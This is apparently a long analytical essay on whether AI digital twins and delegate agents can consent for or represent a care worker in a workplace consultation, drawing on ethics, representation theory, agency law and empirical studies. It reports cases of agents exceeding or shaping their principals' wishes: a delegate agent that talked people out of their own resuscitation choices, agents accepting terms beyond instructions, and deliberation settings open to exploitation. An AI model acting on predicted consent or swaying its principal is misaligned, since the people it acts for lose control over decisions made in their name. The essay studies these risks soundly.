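The argument for the P4 compares it with relatives, who are often wrong about what a patient would want. Maria, however, can be asked herself, and the twin can't be more accurate than she is about what she would say, because her answer is what it tries to predict. The cases also differ because a transfusion is meant to benefit the patient, whereas the draft mainly serves clients, the agency and the developer, who all have reasons to prefer a yes.

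Some cases fall between the two. In one that Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to cross an unstable bridge and there is no time to find an interpreter to warn them. It seems permissible to hold them back, since they would surely agree if they knew. A similar case could arise with the care assistant. If a client collapsed while Maria slept and nobody could reach her, paramedics might reasonably open her private shift notes to find out which drugs she had given. They would be right to rely on what she would want, but only because the emergency couldn't wait, and it would not permit anyone to read her notes the next day.

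Predictions based on a person's values are also more dangerous when that person could answer. Suppose Maria objects to the draft partly because of the reprimand. A twin that infers her deeper values might classify her objection as leftover resentment and recommend the draft anyway. If asked, Maria could explain that the reprimand taught her how the agency uses complaints. The P4 would disregard a fear of needles in much the same way, but Enoch thinks treating a conscious patient against his will raises a problem of sovereignty even if he refuses only out of fear.

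If a rule needs Maria's consent, the difficulty of asking her doesn't remove that need. A defender of proxies could object that asking everyone is impractical because, as Hidalgo observed, few people take part in consultations, and an AI system may need thousands of rules. But a surgeon with a full waiting room may not save time by operating on conscious patients whose consent a model has predicted. Many rules don't need the consent of every person they affect, because an employer or a parliament has the right to make them. To rely on that, the developer would have to show that someone has such a right here, and could still use the twin to learn what might be wrong with the draft.

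### A thousand care workers

Suppose the rule does need consent and would affect 1,000 care workers. If asked, 800 would agree and 200 would refuse. The developer's model correctly identifies 90% of those who would agree but only 50% of those who would refuse.

| | Would agree | Would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts yes | 720 | 100 | 820 |
| Model predicts no | 80 | 100 | 180 |
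| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 720 of the workers who would agree and 100 of those who would refuse, which makes it 82% accurate. It wrongly predicts yes for the other 100 who would refuse, so 12% of its 820 predicted yes answers are wrong. If the developer treats every predicted yes as consent, half of the workers who would refuse will be counted as consenting.

The model's predictions correlate with the workers' answers at about 0.42, twice the correlation for digital twins in the megastudy, so this isn't an unusually bad model. But predicting that everybody would agree would be 80% accurate.

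The problem gets worse as the rule becomes more controversial. If only 500 of the workers would agree and the model's success rates stayed the same, it would predict 700 yes answers, 250 of them (36%) for workers who would refuse. The model would still be 70% accurate, about as accurate as patients' relatives.

A pollster might be happy with the first set of forecasts, because they predict 82% support and the true level is 80%. But for consent, the 720 correct predictions can't make up for the 100 wrong ones, because her colleagues' willingness to let the assistant monitor them doesn't give anyone permission to monitor Maria.

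The developer could check some of the predictions by asking the 180 workers whom the model expects to refuse, which would find the 80 who actually agree. But the 820 workers whom the model expects to agree include 100 who refuse, and the only sure way to find them is to ask all 820.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 800 of 1,000 workers would agree to a rule and 200 would refuse, and the developer applies the rule only to the 800. A second developer asks all 1,000 workers, and the same 800 say yes.

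Each worker on the second list knows about the rule and has permitted it, while nobody on the first list has done anything to permit it. The first developer's 800 workers may not know that the rule exists, in which case they can't object to it, set conditions or change their minds. Some of them might approve if they found out later, but they had not consented when the reports began.

The forecasts also cover only the questions that the developer chose. Perhaps 800 workers would accept immediate reports, but 950 would prefer that the assistant tell the worker first. A perfect model could predict this too, if the developer thought to ask. Real workers can propose the change themselves. They can also bargain for something in return, such as longer visits, whereas the developer has little reason to find out the most that Maria would demand.

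Even a perfect model would predict different answers from Maria depending on who asked her and when. She might accept if her manager asked at the end of a long shift, but refuse if a colleague asked after the workers had compared their rotas. The model can predict both answers correctly, but that doesn't determine which should count. Somebody also chooses the time and the wording when the second developer asks Maria herself, but she can say that she wants to talk to her colleagues first.

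Finally, people may agree to something only on condition that someone asks them. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Some of the 800 workers may feel the same way about the rule. The model would correctly predict that they would say yes if asked, but it would be a mistake to infer that they don't mind being left out of the decision.

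The developer could try to fix this by asking the model whether Maria would mind if they relied on its forecast. If the model predicts that she would, that is a reason to wake her or wait. If it predicts that she wouldn't, the developer has a second predicted yes, but Maria hasn't said yes to either question. Further forecasts would have the same defect. Maria would have to agree to something herself, even if only to let a proxy answer for her.

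## What a proxy without authorization can contribute

Until Maria agrees to something, neither the persona nor the twin has her authorization. But many people speak for others without authorization, and some of them do a lot of good. Martin Luther King Jr. represented Black Americans without being elected, and a neighbour who complains to the city council about a dangerous crossing may be speaking for everyone on the street, though none of them asked. Political theorists have studied what makes such people representatives and what they owe to those they speak for. Their work helps settle how the developer may use a twin's answer without counting it as Maria's consent.

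### Claims to speak for someone

Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that theorists have paid too much attention to elections. On this account, representation consists of claims that people make and others accept, ignore or dispute. Saward's example of the singer Bono, who lobbied Western governments over African debt, fits a language-model proxy quite well.

| Part of the claim | Bono | Maria's twin |
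|---|---|---|
| Maker, who puts the claim forward | Anyone who presents Bono as a spokesman | The developer |
| Subject, which stands for someone | Bono | The twin |
| Object, the picture of those represented | Indebted societies as needing relief | Maria as a worker who accepts the draft |
| Referent, the real people or things | Those societies themselves | Maria herself |
| Audience | Western politicians | The people at the consultation |

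Any portrayal of a person is somebody's selective picture of them. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* separates two relations that the word "represent" covers: acting for someone, which involves two parties, and portraying someone *as* something, which adds a third element. The twin represents Maria as accepting the draft, but it doesn't follow that the twin acts for her.

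Saward thinks every such claim is open to dispute, because the people it portrays can "read back" and ask, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A claim can also silence them by making their presence seem unnecessary. Maria can't dispute a portrait that the developer shows to other people while she sleeps. Saward therefore recommends asking what the people portrayed think of a claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims.

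Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes its title from a 2000 complaint in *The Economist* that campaign groups were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". Yet the World Bank had included Oxfam in talks on debt relief as a representative of the world's poor. Montanaro calls such groups self-appointed representatives. They claim to speak for others without being elected or holding public office, and the relevant decision-makers accept the claim.

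Montanaro insists on the word "representative" because representatives have obligations to the people they represent. If Oxfam represents the poor, it answers to them as well as to its donors and members, and people can criticize it for neglecting them. The same reasoning applies to a developer who calls the twin a testing tool but lets the consultation count its vote. The obligations fall on the developer because the twin did not appoint itself.

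### How an audience creates a spokesperson

Like Rehfeld, Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, makes the role depend on the audience, so people can become informal representatives even if they meant to speak only for themselves. Salkin lists four ways an audience can confer the role. It may attribute someone's statements to the group, treat that person as a credible source on the group, rely on their word about what its members want, or invite them to stand in for the group.

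Salkin writes about people and organizations, but an audience can do all four with software. If the minutes say "care workers accepted clause 3" because the twin did, the audience has attributed the twin's statement to the workers. This can happen against the developer's wishes, for example if the developer built the twin only to find confusing wording but the agency starts quoting it as the night shift's opinion. Salkin argues that unwilling representatives with a lot of influence sometimes have to disavow the role. The developer would have a similar reason to correct the agency, and would be better placed than most to do so.

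Salkin also proposes a test that an audience should apply before treating anyone as a spokesperson. It must be reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in that context. The person must be willing, and must either have the group's authorization or be someone the group would authorize. The audience must also have rebutted any standing presumption against treating that person as a spokesperson.

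The twin does badly on the knowledge condition because current twins are weak at predicting how individuals would answer new questions, and it is unclear what willingness would mean for a model. The authorization condition is more favourable to the twin than it looks, because "would have" allows a forecast of what the person would authorize. If Maria would gladly let the twin raise her concerns, that is a reason to let it. But Salkin holds that conceding something on a group's behalf requires actual authorization. So a forecast might help to justify listening to the twin, but not accepting a concession from it.

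### Duties for whoever runs the proxy

Unelected representatives can misdescribe people, bargain away their claims and ignore their complaints. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, argues that it can still be permissible for them to speak for an oppressed or marginalized group if they accept two sets of duties. They must use their influence against the injustice the group faces, and they must treat its members as equals. When these duties conflict, equal treatment normally takes priority. The table applies the main duties of equal treatment to the care assistant.

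| Duty | What the twin can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Search Maria's files | Ask Maria and her colleagues |
| Be transparent | Produce a record of its answers | Tell Maria that the twin exists and show her the record |
| Welcome criticism | Revise an answer if someone enters a correction | Give workers a way to complain, and act on what they say |
| Tolerate dissent | Describe disagreements it predicts | Report that some workers reject the twin's answers |
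| Avoid making the group dependent | Very little | Help workers to send spokespeople of their own |

A twin with access to messages could perform more of these duties by writing to Maria before each meeting. But once it consults her, reports back and accepts her corrections, it is close to becoming a delegate agent.

The duty to act against injustice gives the developer a conflict of interest, because it earns money if the care agency buys the assistant. Salkin's representatives may be vain or badly informed, but they are supposed to be on the group's side. The developer might consult fairly and still be the wrong party to press care workers' demands against a customer.

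*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to people's influence when models replace them in research and product development. It reviews sixteen proposals for such replacement, three of them commercial products. Fourteen proposals mention speed, while eight mention cost, eight demographic diversity, and six protecting participants from harm. Ten are broadly in favour of substitution, five are mixed and one is critical.

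Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles, which better models might overcome, from intrinsic ones. One practical obstacle is that a trained model still reflects the attitudes of its training period. A model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns changed after March of that year.

The intrinsic obstacles arise because participants do more than supply data. They can refuse to answer, drop out, complain, or take a concern to a regulator or a newspaper. Replacing them with a model gives the developer some of these powers and eliminates others. Simulating a minority group to make a project more inclusive can therefore leave the group's members with less influence than they had as research subjects.

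Another intrinsic objection is that researchers can't understand a twin's answers as they would a person's. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien who walks into a laboratory and presses "2" on a scale for comparing websites. The researcher can't tell whether the alien prefers the first site, because interpreting a person's answer depends on being able to imagine trading places with them. This objection seems less serious than the loss of power, because a researcher who has compared a twin's answers with many people's answers can learn what a "2" predicts without imagining trading places with the twin.

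The paper allows for substitutes if participants help set the agenda and can supervise the models that stand in for them. It also suggests asking people whether they want to give up their role. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly concludes that models can complement human participants but not replace them.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) respond to similar concerns by setting conditions for using simulations in consequential decisions. They argue that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or simulate without accountability.

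Their first condition addresses more than inaccuracy, because data about a group often comes from the policies that disadvantaged it. The agency's disciplinary file, for instance, may show that night workers often leave clients early. A twin that predicts this would match the file, even though the schedule caused the early departures. Luo and colleagues want developers to check simulations against what communities report about their own lives, and to treat a mismatch as a failure of the model. This rule makes sense for questions about how the agency treats its workers, but less sense for questions about how often the sensors misfire.

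They also warn that a simulation can gain authority simply by entering the official record. Officials may acknowledge at first that it is provisional, but later models may use it as a baseline.

On their account, participation means helping to choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model. Accountability requires a record of who made each important choice, validation by someone other than the party that commissioned the simulation, and a formal way for affected people to contest it. If there is only one draft to assess, the developer could surely just ask the night workers about it instead of gathering them to design a simulation. The extra work makes more sense if the workers help to build a model once and the developer then uses it to compare hundreds of possible rotas.

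### Children, future people and people who are asleep

Some people can't authorize anyone to represent them. A two-year-old can't appoint a lawyer, and someone who will be born in 2090 can't object to a decision made this year about nuclear waste. Others will make such decisions anyway, so leaving these people unrepresented would only make them easier to ignore.

Young children are usually represented by a guardian, whom the law recognizes and a court can remove. A guardian's main task is to protect the child's interests, not to predict what the child would decide. A perfect replica of a toddler would be a poor guardian because it would refuse a needed injection, just as the toddler would. Guardianship is also temporary, because children gradually gain the right to decide for themselves.

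Future people usually have advocates. Saward notes that theorists such as Andrew Dobson, Robyn Eckersley and Robert Goodin have tried to extend representation to future generations and to nature, including through stewardship and seats for proxy representatives. A model could help an advocate work out who might be harmed in sixty years. Having the model speak as a particular woman in 2090 adds little evidence, because there is no real person to compare her with, and a vivid character may make a guess seem like testimony.

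Salkin also considers people who have views but whom representatives can't easily reach. For prisoners, a representative should consult friends, relatives or lawyers who are in contact with them. For people who have disappeared, a representative may need to consult others who were once in a similar situation. Undocumented migrants may be safer staying hidden, which makes them hard to consult in advance, so representatives have a stronger duty to let these migrants criticize them afterwards.

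None of this gives anyone a guardian's power over Maria, because unlike a child who needs a guardian, she can decide for herself once she is awake. The developer can reschedule the meeting, send her the draft, or leave her part of the decision open until she has seen it.

### Five kinds of standing

An unauthorized proxy could have several kinds of standing in the consultation, which differ in what other people may do based on its output.

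| Standing, weakest first | What others may do |
|---|---|
| Evidence about opinion | Revise their estimate of what care workers think |
| Source of objections | Investigate a possible fault in the draft |
| Advocacy | Let the proxy argue the workers' side in the meeting |
| Rebuttable presumption | Treat its answer as Maria's until she says otherwise |
| Binding agreement | Hold Maria to its answer |

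A proxy can provide evidence about opinion quickly and cheaply, and even a weak forecast is better than the developer's own guess if it correlates somewhat with real answers. But readers may forget how weak the forecast was. Luo and colleagues' warning about the official record applies here, so the developer should publish the proxy's past accuracy beside its answer and remove the forecast once real answers exist.

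A proxy can raise useful objections even when it is wrong about Maria. If it objects that the agency might discipline workers before checking a report, the developer can look up the agency's procedure to see whether the objection holds. Using a proxy this way can also spare people some distress, a motive that Agnew and colleagues acknowledge remains despite the practical obstacles. For example, a developer could test a harsh draft on simulated workers before showing it to real workers, whom it might frighten.

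An empty list of objections, however, means very little, because in the study of public comments on federal rules, models opposed proposals outright far less often than people did. A developer can also use a list of objections to overcome resistance instead of fixing the draft. Luo and colleagues describe the same double use on a larger scale, noting that a simulation of immigrant communities could improve their access to healthcare or help a government plan deportations.

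Advocacy goes further because the proxy answers other parties and presses them. Salkin thinks outsiders are sometimes the better spokespeople, such as when speaking up would expose a group's own members to serious harm. Care workers who fear losing shifts are a plausible example. But this argument supports an advocate for night workers in general much more than it supports Maria's twin, because a twin that mentions the reprimand in her voice would expose her to the retaliation she wanted to avoid.

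An advocate can also take the place of the people they speak for. Salkin quotes the journalist George Monbiot's complaint that because world leaders regard Bono as the representative of the poor, "the poor are not invited to speak". The temptation to substitute a proxy for the workers is stronger because it is always available and has no travel expenses. It would help to give the proxy speaking time only in addition to the workers' own, and to introduce it as an argument against the draft that the developer has commissioned.

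Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer would send Maria the twin's answer and treat it as hers unless she replied by a certain date. This is reasonable for minor, reversible settings. The assistant has to remind her about her pills somehow, so if the twin predicts that she prefers a vibration to a spoken message, the assistant can start with a vibration and let her change it.

Presuming agreement to the reporting rule would require the people with the least time to do the work of objecting. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, the model predicted a yes for 100 who would refuse. If half of them read the notice and objected, the rule would still bind the other 50 based on an answer they never gave. The developer could not take their silence as agreement either. Salkin allows that an absence of dissent can be some evidence of support, but in marginalized groups it is hard to distinguish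 from the effects of being silenced.

The need for an agreement that others can rely on doesn't give the twin authority to bind the workers. The agency, for example, may have to hire staff to handle reports, and it can't do that if every absent worker may reopen the rule. This is a reason to find someone who can commit the workers, such as a union they have authorized.

Salkin's main historical example is Booker T. Washington, who in 1895 promised white Southerners the "patient, sympathetic help of my race" and called agitation for social equality folly. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that white Americans were only too ready to reply, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it." Washington's unauthorized concession did not morally bind other Black Americans, but it made it harder for them to ask for more. A twin's agreement could similarly hurt Maria without binding her, because the agency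 would start the next negotiation from the terms the twin accepted.

### Why a simulated no differs from a simulated yes

These arguments suggest an asymmetry. A simulated no can justify stopping to ask Maria, but a simulated yes can't justify going ahead without her.

Part of the explanation is that a predicted no leads only to asking Maria a question, which doesn't require her permission. A predicted yes leads to monitoring her at work, which may well require her permission, and the twin can't give it. Also, if the twin wrongly predicts a no, the developer only wastes a phone call, but if it wrongly predicts a yes, Maria may find out about the rule when the agency disciplines her.

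The costs alone support only a modest asymmetry. Suppose going ahead against Maria's wishes does harm $h$, asking her first costs $d$, and $q$ is the probability that she would refuse. If asking prevents the harm, it is worth doing when

$$q\,h > d.$$

With the figures used earlier (80% of workers accept, and twins correlate with them at 0.2), $q$ is 36% after a simulated no and 16% after a simulated yes. The twin's answer therefore affects the decision only if the burden of asking is between 16% and 36% of the harm. If the burden is smaller, the developer should ask whatever the twin's answer is. If it is larger, then by this calculation the developer should not ask even after a no. The asymmetry is stronger where the rule requires Maria's permission, because an 84% chance that she would give it does not meet that requirement.

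An unauthorized proxy may raise a claim that Maria might have, but it may not give one up for her. This asymmetry is better stated in terms of claims than in terms of "yes" and "no", which can mislead. Someone who accepts a draft would answer "yes" to "Do you accept the draft?" but "no" to "Do you object to the draft?"

This version also covers a case where the twin objects to clause 3 and asks that the assistant tell the worker within an hour of making a report, and the developer agrees and regards the matter as closed. The twin's objection conceded that reports may go to the agency first, which Maria rejects, and the twin said nothing about the other clauses. The developer may use the objection as a reason to look again at clause 3, but can't treat the twin's remedy as sufficient or its silence as acceptance.

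Someone could try to exploit the rule to block the draft by generating simulated refusals every week. But a simulated refusal is only a reason to ask Maria, and it doesn't block the draft. Once she has answered, running the twin again gives no reason to ask her again unless the draft or her circumstances have changed.

### When waiting is dangerous

Suppose a client with diabetes is taken to hospital on a Saturday. The assistant had detected the missed insulin, but no rule allowed it to tell anyone. The developer wants to switch on immediate reports to the agency that night. Maria's twin predicts that she would refuse, and the next meeting with the night workers is nine days away.

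If a simulated no meant that everything had to stop, other clients would be at risk for nine days because of a forecast that is probably wrong. But stopping to ask need not take nine days, since the developer could reach Maria and several of her colleagues by phone at the start of their shift.

The twin's reason may also show which part of the plan can wait. If the reason is that the agency would blame workers, the assistant could alert an on-call nurse that a client needs insulin, without recording who was on duty. That protects the client almost as well and leaves the disputed part for the meeting.

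If the two parts can't be separated and nobody answers the phone, the developer should probably switch the reports on because of the danger to clients. The measure should be as narrow as that danger. It could cover only insulin, expire on the day of the meeting, and bar the agency from disciplining anyone on the basis of a report. The developer would also owe the workers a prompt explanation. The same would be true if the twin had predicted a yes. So the danger of delay can outweigh the reason that a simulated no provides, but it doesn't give a simulated yes any additional force.

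Emergency planners have made a similar distinction between their policy and the procedures for carrying it out. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), an official explained that their policy of protecting life did not change. The simulations helped them find better procedures, and they regarded the output as "baseline data" that was only as good as the information they had supplied. A simulated crowd can show that an exit is too narrow, but planners widen it because they have a duty to the people who will use it, and they don't need the simulated crowd's approval.

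## Delegates that a person instructs, reviews and can dismiss

Once Maria is awake, nobody needs to predict her answer. She can read the draft before a shift, tell an agent what she will accept, and have it attend the afternoon meeting while she sleeps. If the agent agrees to something there, its agreement starts from her instructions. Whether that agreement is still hers by the end of the meeting depends on every step from her first instruction to her power to dismiss the agent.

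Many people already delegate smaller matters to software. Consumer agents shop, book travel and post messages for their users, and some people run their own agents with OpenClaw, a system for autonomous personal agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist whose ChatGPT agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. An agent that wrongly accepts a reporting rule could do Maria much more harm than that.

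### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes judge-made law, and US courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) shows that they want another (the agent) to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees.

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Suppose Maria sends a human friend to the meeting and tells him to accept a clause that lets the assistant report to the agency only after the worker has been told. He has actual authority to accept that clause, but not one that lets the assistant report immediately.

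Apparent authority protects the people on the other side. It exists when they reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. If Maria emails the developer that her friend speaks for her on the whole rule, but privately tells her friend never to accept reports to families, the developer may be able to hold her to those reports if her friend accepts them.

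This second rule excludes the twin that the developer built without telling Maria. The care agency may believe that the twin speaks for her, but only because the developer said so. On Rehfeld's theory, the audience's acceptance would make the twin a representative, but in agency law it gives the twin no authority because Maria did nothing to create the belief.

Telling Maria about the twin lets her object to it, but may also oblige her to. Under the rule on estoppel, a person who knows that others believe an agent has her authority, and that they might act on that belief, must take reasonable steps to correct them. If she doesn't, she may be liable to anyone who justifiably relied on the belief and suffered a loss as a result.

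### When the agent is software

These rules apply to Maria's friend but not directly to her software. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person, and it treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Desai and Riedl add that software can't consent to the relationship and doesn't fear penalties. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to honour the deal themselves, lose their pay or face punitive damages, and much of agency law relies on that threat. Kolt (2026) also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

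Electronic-transactions law instead treats what the program does as the act of the person using it. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Most US states have a similar rule. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national laws from the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this attribution.

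In one respect, this treats Maria more harshly than agency law would. If her friend accepted family reports against her instructions, his acceptance wouldn't bind her unless she had given the developer reason to think he could accept them. If her software did the same, the developer could presume that she had accepted them herself. US statutes often let people undo mistakes they make with another party's program, but that protection doesn't cover mistakes by their own program. Maria would still have some defences, because UNCITRAL leaves the consequences of attribution to other law, such as the law of mistake, and a consultation about a workplace rule may not create a contract.

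The same rule works in her favour against the twin. The developer uses the twin to produce an answer, so the answer would seem to be the developer's own act.

Attribution determines who bears the loss when a program goes wrong, but it doesn't show that Maria agreed to anything. The older idea of actual authority is still the better guide to whether she did. Desai and Riedl suggest a way to combine the two. They treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, since software can be made unable to do what a human agent is only forbidden to do. Their main example is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. An agent can order from a shop only what the shop's API allows.

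The consultation could have a similar gate. Maria would file her limits in advance, and the meeting's software would display them to everyone and reject any acceptance outside them. The developer and the agency would then know the extent of her agent's authority without trusting what the agent tells them. A human agent could lie about his instructions, and the other side might find out only in court.

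However, the developer would also run the gate, and perhaps the agent. Agency law bars a human agent from acting for an adverse party in the same deal unless the principal consents after hearing the material facts. Desai and Riedl found no equivalent of such duties of loyalty in the standard theory of software agents, and they want developers to train models to follow them. Until such training works, it would be safer for Maria's union or another provider to host her agent.

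### Instructions that don't cover everything

No set of instructions covers every decision, so agency law also recognizes implied authority. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, though two other services would have charged $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because a reasonable person with the same instructions could have believed that the boss would approve.

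An agent's implied authority is wide for matters that the principal left open and very narrow for terms that the principal specified. Maria specified that the worker must hear first. Suppose the meeting changes the clause so that the assistant tells the worker and the agency at the same moment. A reasonable friend would see that the new clause drops her condition, even though an agent could reason that the worker still hears promptly and that the compromise is close to what she wanted. The boss, by contrast, cared about the deadline and left the method open, so an agent would have wide authority over the method.

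Because it is odd to ask what a language model reasonably believes, the developer can ask whether a reasonable person who had read Maria's instructions would have thought they covered the clause. Anyone with the transcript can apply this version of the test without a theory of what happens inside the model.

An agent that asked Maria about every change would avoid such errors, but she would soon stop reading the questions. Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 compare this with cookie banners, which mostly taught people to click without thinking (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, 2026). They suggest that an agent could ask only when it departs from what its user expects, though nobody knows how large a departure should prompt a question. For sensitive decisions, the system could require the user to prove their identity, which is harder to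 do absent-mindedly than pressing "yes".

### Deliberating while the user is away

Habermolt, a platform run by Low and colleagues, puts most of this cycle into practice. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions.

An agent interviews each new user and writes what seems worth keeping into a "memory", a plain text that the user can read and edit. The agent uses the same memory in every deliberation. The user also sets a "heartbeat", which is how often the agent looks for new deliberations to join. When it joins one, it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the statements that the agents have proposed. The user needn't know that the deliberation exists. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

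The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the group's statement from the agents' rankings. It compares the statements in pairs, counting how many agents rank each one above the other. A statement that beats every rival wins, and a further rule settles cases where statement A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Deliberations have no rounds, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits a ranking.

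Existing rankings don't include newly proposed statements. Suppose Maria's agent has ranked four statements A, B, C, D, and another agent proposes E, which allows immediate reports to families. The platform inserts E in the middle of her agent's list, making it A, B, E, C, D. Low and colleagues regard this as an unbiased starting point, and the agent can move E at its next heartbeat. Until then, the platform counts Maria as preferring E to C and D, although neither she nor her agent has compared E with either. Her only authorization for this automatic placement is having joined the platform.

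Low and colleagues tested whether opinions written from memory reflected their users by measuring how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and gets closer to 1 as the texts become more alike.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
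| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

The agents hosted elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, so one model's tendencies probably don't explain the result. Longer user memories didn't help either, as opinions resembled the others slightly more when the memory was longer (a correlation of 0.15).

Only 33 opinions came after an interview, and people may have asked for interviews on the topics that divided them most. Similar opinions can also be accurate, since people sometimes agree. But the most likely explanation is again that the opinions reflect the model's default view when an agent has no notes on the topic. If Maria's memory file covers her job and family but not monitoring, her agent has little reason to believe she wants it to speak on the subject.

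The winning statements can also be hard to act on. Low and colleagues had two models judge ten methods of producing a group statement across ten deliberations. The judges rated the platform's own method highest for producing statements that agents would recognize as theirs. But on a five-point scale for how easily a policymaker could act on the statement, it scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other, while a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Maria's agent might therefore accept a statement that reports should "respect workers and protect clients", but the developer could not treat this as acceptance of any particular clause.

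### Equal mandates, unequal influence

Two workers could give their agents identical instructions about the draft and still get different results. Anthis and colleagues tested this in 5,947 deliberations among agents for simulated people. Models refused to discuss biological research in another 53. The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

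Each simulated person first stated the division they wanted. Let $p_k$ be the percentage they gave to priority $k$ and $g_k$ the percentage in the group's final budget. Their influence is

$$S = 100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|p_k-g_k|.$$

Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 for the four priorities but got 25 for each would score 80. A score of 100 means the group adopted that person's budget exactly.

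The researchers randomly varied six things about each agent.

| What varied | Effect on influence |
|---|---|
| Message length, from 5 to 100 words | Longer messages had more influence |
| Cooperativeness, from 1 to 10 | Less cooperative agents had more |
| Style, from personal stories to structured logic | No significant effect |
| Stating the person's preferred figures | Stating them helped, and exaggerating them helped less |
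| Speaking order | Later speakers had more |
| Model | Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least; GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal |

With so many deliberations, even small effects would be statistically significant. The people were also simulated, and one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote every budget, so some of the effects may reflect what that model responds to. But a second experiment, with five Gemini models as the agents, found the same effects of instructions and speaking order, and a smaller difference between models.

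Maria's authorization is still valid, and her agent may accept the final draft, within its instructions, as the best version on offer. But the draft may be worse for her only because the app's default settings made her agent brief and polite, or because it spoke first. People who know about these settings could also exploit them, a risk that worried 80% of the 746 people who later tried the process themselves. The developer can remove some of the advantage by giving every agent the same word limit, changing the speaking order each round and asking them all for figures. Equalizing the models is harder, because workers who pay for their own agents may have better ones than workers who can't afford to.

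### Review that few people use

Habermolt lets users change anything their agents have done. They can edit an opinion, tell the agent to rewrite it or withdraw it, and change a ranking or the memory itself. Since users aren't present when their agents act, the platform emails each of them weekly about one recent action. A model compares every unreviewed action with the user's memory and estimates the risk that it misrepresents them. The email puts the riskiest action at the top, with a link to the editing page. This check seems weakest on topics missing from the memory, where users need it most, because the model has nothing to compare the opinion with.

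Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own software, only 8 had ever revised one. Corrections mostly reached the agent's memory and so affected its later opinions, but they didn't change what it had already said in similar deliberations. If, in March, Maria corrects her agent's view of family reports, its opinions from January and February still count until she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse the more an agent does for its user.

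The political theorist David Runciman holds that people are represented only if they can object to what others do in their name and their objection makes a difference. They don't have to approve each act in advance or even follow what their representative is doing. On this view, Habermolt's users may have been represented even if most of them never looked at what their delegates did.

About 9% of users revised something. The rest changed nothing, but that is poor evidence that their agents were right. If every user checked their agent's work and corrected any mistakes, about 9% had a mistake to correct. If only one in ten checked, nearly 90% of those who did found something to change. Low and colleagues have no record of how many users checked, and some revisions may have been changes of mind.

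So an agent can keep its authority when a person could object but doesn't, though this doesn't show that the agent used that authority well. The person must also have a real chance to object. If Maria got an email on Friday about a rule that took effect on Wednesday, she would have nothing to decide. She also can't object to opinions she doesn't know exist, so for anything as serious as the reporting rule, her agent should ask her and wait for her reply.

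### When the report changes the principal's mind

Even a principal who reads every report may not be an independent check on the delegate. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, were asked to train a GPT-4o agent that would decide about resuscitation for them if they lost the capacity to decide. They entered the activities they valued, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of an illness with the family divided. In each, they recorded their own choice before the agent recommended one and gave reasons. Their feedback was added to the prompt for the next scenario.

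The participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. But that figure combines two different things.

| | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Same as the person's own first choice | 56 |
| Opposite to it, but the person then agreed | 9 |
| Opposite to it, and the person disagreed | 10 |

The agent predicted people's choices in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Always giving the group's most common choice for each scenario would have matched 53, but that would require seeing their choices first. When the agent recommended the opposite of what people had chosen, it persuaded them almost half the time.

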